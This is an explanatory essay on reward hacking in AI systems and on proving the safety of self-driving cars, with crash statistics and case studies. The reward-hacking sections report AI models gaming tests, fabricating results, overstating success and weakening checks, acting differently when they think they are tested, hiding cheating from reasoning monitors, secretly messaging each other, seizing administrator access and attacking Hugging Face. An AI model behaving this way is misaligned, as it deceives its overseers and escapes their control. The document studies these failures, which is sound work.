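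Rewards can also create feedback loops. If a website shows popular adverts in larger type, an advert that gets a few extra clicks by luck becomes larger, gets more clicks and may eventually dominate the page. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for MIRI, describes a 2026 case at OpenAI. The company had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins excessively.

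Finally, some physical device has to compute the reward. A program that plays a board game with a robot arm could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. Researchers call this wireheading. Amodei and colleagues thought it especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent could then get more reward by coercing that person.

### Why this differs from confusion

The pedestrian detector in the delivery vans fails at night because it processes dark images poorly, so a better detector would fail less often. A robot that pours bleach down the drain, by contrast, has made no mistake about bleach, drains or its reward. Improving its vision or planning would not correct the behaviour, and might help it empty the bottle faster.

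Reward hacking can also look like success, because a company that checks its robot's reward will see the reward go up. When a detector fails because conditions have changed, checking a random sample of its answers will show the drop in accuracy. Unlike goal misgeneralization, reward hacking can happen without any change in conditions.

If this account is right, more skilful systems should find more loopholes. Researchers have tested this several times, with less consistent results than the account implies.

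### The boat that kept circling

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race well, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. This took some skill, since a less skilled program would have missed the timing. But one program in one game can't show how reward hacking changes with skill.

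### Bigger agents in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied how skilled the agents were. They wrote nine flawed rewards across four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward, then scored them on a "true" reward that the training had not used.

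With five of the nine rewards, bigger agents did worse on the true reward. With four of those five, the drop came suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true aim included short journeys, but the flawed reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller agents let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway drove faster. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the people on the ramp were stuck.

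A designer who checked these rewards beforehand might well have approved them, because in most cases the flawed reward was positively correlated with the true one, even in fully trained agents that were hacking. Pan and colleagues found no hacking where the correlation was very high. They also built detectors that compared each agent with a smaller, trusted one, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

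Two of the five cases are less convincing than the traffic cases because they depend on what one counts as the true reward. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's health risk more than the smaller ones did. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward was the patient's costs, and the larger agents used more insulin. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and restrictions low on average, but the true reward included the political damage from acting before people could see an outbreak. Some patients and mayors would prefer the larger agents.

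In Riverraid, agents earned reward for surviving while rarely shooting. Larger agents flew better, so they also scored more points in the game. Even in this game, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

### Optimising a learned reward

Chatbots learn largely from reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly against a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) in place of people. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,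 to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the imitation scores highest. The gold score then followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here R is the improvement over the model's ordinary answers, and d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from those (it is the square root of a standard quantity called KL divergence). For this method,

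d² = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The constant α is the early rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which the imitation's flaws reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, so the improvement is d(1 − 0.25d). It peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers raises d to about 3.16 and lowers the improvement to 0.66, although the imitation rates those answers higher. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from selections among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with the formula d(α − β log d).

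Random error in the imitation can't explain the fall. If its score is the true score plus independent noise, choosing the top answer partly selects for lucky noise, and only part of the apparent gain is real. With normally distributed scores, that part is

variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. The true score would keep rising, but more slowly than it seemed to.

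Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimisation then pushes the language model towards answers far longer than any in that data, where the rule no longer holds. Like other brittle systems, the reward model fails on unfamiliar inputs, but here the optimisation produces those inputs.

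Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem, but a larger language model did not make it worse. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, with almost the same gap between imitation and gold scores. This counts against the claim that more skilled models always hack more, though the researchers tried only two sizes and considered neither model capable of actively manipulating its judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that others have since found the same rise and fall when developers train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

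### Cheating by frontier models

Since about 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of this training uses tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. A model can pass by writing good code, but also by detecting the tests and returning the expected answers.

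In June 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that leading models were exploiting such flaws in its own tasks. METR also tested different instructions, and Rogero reproduces the results. With the original prompt, models cheated in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and saying that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers reduced it to 70%. When the prompt asked for only methods that the designer probably intended, the rate was 95%. Vague instructions are therefore unlikely to explain the cheating.

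Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause by comparing four pairs of openly available models. Each pair was the same model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used eight invented situations, most of which did not involve code. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, an agent had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty, and a loose automatic check would accept a made-up summary.

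In all four pairs, the trained model exploited such loopholes more often than the untrained one, by between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others. This supports the link with skill, but exploitation and skill are hard to separate because some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder situations to cheat. Giving a trained model more time to reason raised its rate of exploitation only slightly, and in some situations lowered it.

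By mid-2026, cheating was making AI capabilities harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, meaning how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. OpenAI also acknowledged in its documentation, as quoted by R&D World, that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

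People who use these models for real work encounter the same behaviour. The research group Transluce searched records of coding sessions for cases where agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and that nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### From cheating to sabotage

Reward hacking can lead to worse behavior than gaming a coding test. Anthropic's *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* (November 2025) found that when a model learned to hack its rewards in training, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, though training had not rewarded any of these behaviors. Rogero writes that further training on human feedback removed them from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model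 only by chatting with it would therefore have missed the problem.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate test. Signs of misalignment rose clearly when a training run began to hack its reward, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise.

The best-known remedy is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model may still hack, but hacking no longer involves defying anyone, and it seems to generalise less to other bad behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculated models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never hacked. *Shallow Beliefs* also tested teaching the model the same idea beforehand through specially written documents. The model then maintained, even in debate, that hacking was compatible with good behaviour, but this gave no such protection.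 The reason the prompts work is poorly understood, and Rogero cites evidence that they can leave behind bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

### Have the rates risen or fallen?

Anthropic's models cheated less over 2026 on tests designed to elicit cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares that model, announced in April, with the earlier Opus 4.6 on tasks that have no honest solution. The figures cited here come from *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the card. In November, the pseudonymous researcher peralice compared two later models on a task with a planted shortcut in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026).

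| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks using a graphical interface | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Task with a planted shortcut | Fable 5.1: 57% | Fable 5.2: 34% |

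In the last comparison, Fable 5.2 may look more honest than Fable 5.1 partly because it more often treats planted shortcuts as tests. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited an accidental flaw in the scoring of a public coding task, and it misdescribed some of its own solutions so convincingly that peralice at first suspected that the grader had flagged them wrongly. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

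Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the model's internal state suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed behaviour, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement would persist in ordinary use.

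Reward hacking follows no single trend across developers as models become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol set a record for cheating on METR's software tasks in June, two months after Mythos Preview had improved on Opus 4.6. Rogero compares three other studies of whether more capable models hack more. The software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for the GPT models. A benchmark of impossible coding tasks also showed more hacking by more capable models, except for the Claude models. A third study, of long coding projects, found that more capable models hack less. A model gains less by cheating on a task it can solve honestly, and Rogero reports that some models that behave well on standard tasks start hacking on harder versions. How hard a task is for the model may therefore matter more than the model's ability alone.

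The hacks have become more elaborate. The boat found its lagoon by trial and error, whereas in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encrypted answers online and decoded them.

### Are these just bugs?

One could see reward hacking as an ordinary software fault, the kind most programs have when first run and developers fix once they find it. Amodei and colleagues partly granted this for the simple systems of 2016. OpenAI's sycophancy update fits this view, since the company began withdrawing it within days. The falling rates of reward hacking in Claude models fit it too. Rogero also finds general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces hacking.

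Amodei and colleagues argued that the same few causes keep producing bad rewards in unrelated tasks, so these causes deserve general study and can't be dismissed as careless design. The remedies they listed don't fully remove them. Capping the reward stops an agent from chasing very high scores, but a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can still reach the cap by closing its eyes. Combining several rewards helps unless one trick exploits them all. A newer remedy is to monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. This catches some hacks, but when developers also penalise the suspicious reasoning in training, models can learn to leave it out and keep hacking.

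A flaw in a reward or a test is harder to fix than an ordinary bug, because training continues after the repair and rewards any way around it. The Qwen team, which develops AI models at the Chinese company Alibaba, blocked some of the commands its agents were using to look up answers on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the agents tried other commands.

OpenAI had a much more serious case in 2026. For over two months, models in training exploited an internal system for managing software, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. The company learned of it in early July, when the system crashed. It revoked the models' administrator access, fixed every flaw it knew about and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that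 hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

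## How can anyone show that a rare failure is rare enough?

If a system fails once in a hundred uses, a few thousand tests give a good estimate of its failure rate. Fatal car crashes are far rarer. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company that wants to show its self-driving cars are at least as safe needs evidence about a kind of crash that its test cars may never have.

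### Counting miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF)

To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is below F, the company needs a clean record so long that a fleet with rate F would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−nF) to 0.05 gives

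n = −ln(0.05) ÷ F = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. A fleet with half the human death rate could also fail the test by bad luck, because it has only about a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

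Measuring the rate takes much longer. To know it to within 20% with 95% confidence, a company has to observe about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are more common:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
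| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If self-driving cars had a death rate only 5% lower than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles of driving. Large fleets can collect enough miles to estimate injury and crash rates, but a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car that avoids nearly every minor crash might still have a rare fault that kills people.

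The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that many crashes go unreported. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, such as comparing their own cars' low-risk driving with a human average that includes high-risk driving.

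### What a software update does to the record

The calculation treats every mile as a test of the same car in the same conditions. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that each software update, perhaps one a week, may invalidate the experience gathered before it. Each change in the cars' surroundings may do the same.

Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every Monday. A version with ten times the death rate of human drivers would still have about a 58% chance of going a week without a death. The company therefore can't judge the new version on its own record and has to assume that it behaves much like the old one. That assumption may be reasonable after a map correction, but it is harder to defend after engineers retrain a neural network, because improving one behaviour can change others.

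### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Engineers often improve a self-driving car by driving it until it fails, fixing the fault and driving it again. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that this may never make a car safe enough, because very many kinds of rare situation together make up a sizeable share of what a car meets. These rare situations are called the long tail, or heavy tail.

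Suppose a car can't handle 50 common kinds of hazard, each of which turns up once in a million miles, and 100,000 rare kinds, each of which turns up once in 10 billion miles. In every million miles, it meets about 50 common hazards and 10 rare ones. After 10 million miles of testing, its engineers have probably seen every common kind and fixed them all. They have also seen about 100 rare hazards, nearly all of different kinds, and fixed those too. But about 99,900 rare kinds remain, so the car still meets almost 10 hazards per million miles that it can't handle. Even if every repair works, halving that number would take about 7 billion miles of testing.

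Repairs don't always work, either. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a more recent essay by Koopman, cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Many rare situations are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set includes.

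Koopman doubts that companies will catch enough of these cases for their vehicles to drive without human help within a decade, if ever. The argument is weaker if there are fewer kinds of hazard. If the 10 rare hazards per million miles came from 1,000 kinds instead of 100,000, companies could halve that rate by driving about 70 million miles and fixing each kind they encountered.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

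A log of past hazards gives some evidence about the kinds still missing from it. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind as

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of hazards logged

Suppose a fleet has logged 500 hazards, and 40 of them were each the only one of their kind. Dividing 40 by 500 gives an estimate that about 8% of future hazards will be of a kind not yet logged.

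To see why, imagine removing one entry from the log at random. There is a 40 in 500 chance that it is the only one of its kind and would have been new to anyone who had seen only the other 499. The next hazard on the road should be about as likely to be new. If the company keeps driving until it has logged 5,000 hazards, and 400 kinds appear just once, the estimate is still 8%. Logging ten times as many hazards has not reduced the estimated chance that the next one is new, which is what a heavy tail would produce.

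The result depends on how finely engineers sort the hazards. If they file both of Koopman's scenes under "person near stop sign", the second no longer counts as new. The method also assumes the fleet will keep driving in similar conditions. It estimates only how often unfamiliar hazards will appear, but the company also needs to know how many of them the car would handle safely and how many could kill someone.

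### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the rarity of dangerous events is enough to cause trouble, because nearly all the data a fleet collects contains very little information about them. They disagree that the shape of the tail is the essential problem.

During training, the algorithm computes an adjustment to the network's connection strengths from each example in a batch, then applies the average. Suppose a network is learning to avoid crashes, and the adjustments from ordinary driving vary widely at random but average zero. Only the few dangerous examples then contain useful information, and the random variation in the others obscures it.

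Liu and Feng show that, under simplifying assumptions, if one example in 10ʳ is dangerous, the average over all the data has at least 10ʳ times the variance of an estimate that ignores the ordinary examples. With one dangerous example in a million, training on everything would take at least a million times as much data to reach the same precision. Common methods for unbalanced data can handle up to about 1,000 ordinary examples for each dangerous one, but in driving the ratio is often more than a million to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they provide fewer failures to learn from.

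The factor of a million is probably too pessimistic for some tasks, because ordinary driving also teaches a network something about rare events. A network trained on thousands of examples of people walking along pavements may be better at recognising someone who runs into the road. Liu and Feng themselves regard better generalisation as one possible solution, noting that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours.

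Another remedy is to train mainly on dangerous moments, but engineers first have to decide which moments count as dangerous. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that the data should include near misses as well as crashes, so that the network can also learn from cases in which the car avoided a crash.

### Simulating the dangerous moments

In simulation, engineers can make rare events happen often. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in a million, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those cases, or once per 100 million trips. If engineers simulate only the moments when someone steps out, 10,000 runs will produce about 100 collisions. They multiply the 1% collision rate from these runs by one in a million to get the collision rate per trip, with a typical random error of about 10%. They would need to simulate 10 billion ordinary trips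 to get the same precision.

This is importance weighting, which developers also use to correct for a different mix of day and night images. The estimate can be wrong in several ways. If pedestrians actually step out on one trip in 100,000, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. The simulated pedestrians may move less erratically than real ones, or the simulated camera may give clearer pictures than a real one. The estimate also omits any hazard that nobody simulated, just as the vans' test data omitted snow.

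Over several minutes of city traffic, many road users make many choices, and engineers have to multiply together a weight for each choice whose probability they changed. A few runs can end up with enormous weights and dominate the result. Liu and Feng say that many existing methods therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects. They had earlier developed dense deep reinforcement learning, which trains the simulated traffic to create dangerous situations and learns only from the safety-critical moments. They report that it greatly reduces the variance.

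Engineers can check a simulator against real crash records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a simulator of traffic at a single roundabout. Its vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with a real rate of 1.21, and it also reproduced the mix of crash types and severities in five years of police reports. This is good evidence that the simulator captures how human drivers behave at that roundabout, but not that it would be as accurate elsewhere, or for deaths, which are too rare at one roundabout to provide much of a check.

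### Keeping the car out of the tail

A company can also avoid some rare situations by restricting where and when its cars drive. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as mapped city streets without snow. The company then needs evidence only for those conditions, but it should compare its cars with human drivers in the same conditions. If human drivers on those streets have half the national death rate, the required distance doubles from 275 million miles to 550 million.

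The restriction helps only if the car stays within it. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* discusses the usual fallback, in which a car that can't safely continue puts itself into a "minimal risk condition", typically by stopping. A car needs different versions of this for different faults. If a side camera breaks, it might drive slowly to the next lay-by, but if its steering fails, it may have to brake in its lane.

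Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that stopping is easier than recognising when to stop. A pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather, but a driverless car has to enforce its own limits. It can refuse a trip when the forecast is bad and still get caught in a sudden downpour. It may also miss an unfamiliar input. If the training data contained too few people in yellow clothing, the car may not recognise a road worker as a person. It would then have no reason to stop or to call one of the remote assistants that companies employ for confusing scenes.

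Stopping can also do harm. It inconveniences few people when a delivery robot halts on a pavement, but a car that halts in front of a fire engine may delay a rescue. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department said robotaxis had interfered with its work. In another case, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but it did harm here because the car's picture of its surroundings was wrong.

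### What regulators now accept as proof

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must show that a system drives at least as well as a competent human. But the rules set no single pass mark, such as a number of miles without a death, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft.

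Manufacturers instead have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. For example, a company might claim that its car won't hit a cyclist who emerges from behind a parked van. It could argue that the car slows down wherever its view is blocked, and support this with simulations, track tests and road data. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulators also audit whether the company's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The company must have a safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, monitor its cars after launch and report serious events.

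The rules are not yet binding. One version is a template that each country may choose to adopt. The other is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The UN's Secretary-General received it on 28 July, and it can count as adopted only after a six-month period (United Nations, 2026).

Industry standards differ in how much uncertainty about safety they allow at launch. Koopman and Widen explain that ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, assumes that developers can find and fix enough of these hazards before launch. That may be impossible if much of the risk comes from many different hazards that are each rare. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, allows considerable uncertainty at launch but requires companies to keep measuring safety and correcting problems afterwards. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car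 Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) similarly argue that a company may launch with less statistical confidence if it has tested and engineered its cars carefully and commits to stricter monitoring.

This is a practical answer to Kalra and Paddock's result, but it means launching without proof that deaths will be rare enough. An audit of foreseeable conditions can't cover hazards that nobody foresaw, and monitoring finds some of those only after they have hurt someone. An overall death rate can also hide who is being hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that halve total road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed, and propose separate limits on such patterns.

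Because deaths are so rare, companies also have to monitor events that happen more often, such as hard braking or passing too close to a cyclist. These can reveal a problem within days of an update. But to check how well these events predict deaths, a company needs data on deaths, which again takes hundreds of millions of miles to collect.

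## Can driverless cars be safer than people and still be brittle?

By June 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated as the minimum needed for evidence about deaths. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. But since autumn 2025, Waymo cars have driven past school buses loading children, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, in some cases after the company had updated the software to prevent it. Three earlier crashes, all involving other companies, show in more detail how such failures happen.

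### Williston, Tempe and San Francisco

In the fatal Williston crash of May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway and a Tesla on Autopilot drove under its trailer. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver still had to watch the road. Tesla intended Autopilot for highways without crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Engineers had designed the car's emergency braking mainly to avoid hitting the back of a vehicle ahead, not the side of a trailer.

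The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that the truck should have been visible for at least ten seconds, but neither the car nor its driver braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on Autopilot. It said that Tesla's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for so long.

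On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. According to the NTSB's report, the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It therefore treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane, although she was walking steadily into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

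The software identified her as a collision hazard 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to reduce the effect of false alarms, so the car did not start to slow until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber was relying on the safety driver, who had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

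The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in Koopman and Widen's example belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver in San Francisco knocked the woman into its path on 2 October 2023. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after such an impact, so the car moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

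In both Tempe and San Francisco, a rule that suited common situations caused harm in a rare one. Waiting a second before reacting to a possible false alarm usually spares passengers an unnecessary jolt, and pulling over after a minor collision usually keeps traffic moving. At least one of Waymo's recalls involves a similar conflict between common and rare situations.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

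Waymo compares its driverless record up to June 2026 with human driving in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Phoenix and the Bay Area account for nearly two-thirds of the miles.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
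| An airbag firing in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. The Waymo count includes crashes that were other people's fault and injuries to people outside the car. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

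The human crash rates come from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because denser districts tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for crashes causing any injury, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. It does not adjust the rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

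An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also found a large difference. In the study, described in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers examined 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged about 22% serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

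Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers would have about two crashes in that distance at the study's overall rate, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle runs into the Waymo. IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, which is evidence against the idea that Waymo's cars brake too abruptly.

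### Objections to the comparison

IIHS cautions that about half of all crashes are never reported to the police, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. This makes human drivers look safer in crash records than they are, so the IIHS study probably understates Waymo's advantage.

A more serious problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions researchers rely on. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the descriptions that operators had sent to NHTSA. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the self-driving vehicle had struck the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the operators framed the crashes. Many descriptions also omitted facts recorded elsewhere in the same report, such as police involvement. IIHS's researchers also worked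 from such descriptions and may have missed some reportable crashes, but they would have had to miss more than two-thirds of all reportable crashes to erase the 68% difference.

Robotaxis also have no driver to injure and often carry nobody. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes above a minimum severity, 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones injured someone. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the injury share rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of that gap. Waymo answers that its airbags fire even when the car is empty, and that crashes with airbags have fallen as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply because it means Waymo's cars have fewer violent crashes, as well as fewer people to injure.

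Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re led with Waymo's collaboration. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so old cars explain little of the difference. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate their crash rate.

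The evidence is strong that Waymo has reduced injuries on the ordinary streets where it operates. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and Waymo publishes no separate result for them because it hasn't driven far enough. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so they can't show whether the latest version is as safe as the average. And they exclude freeways, where Waymo has had some of its worst problems.

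### Tesla's robotaxis

No comparison of similar quality exists for Tesla, which began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. An employee initially rode in each car and could intervene, so the early record depends on the employee's vigilance as well as the software. Tesla reported crashes to NHTSA but had the descriptions of early ones withheld as confidential. Researchers also need a reliable count of driverless miles to calculate a crash rate, and Jang notes that only a few operators publish one.

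Tesla's reports of crashes involving driver-assistance systems are poor evidence about driverless cars, because those systems also have a human driver. Tesla accounts for most federal reports of such crashes, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

### Passing stopped school buses

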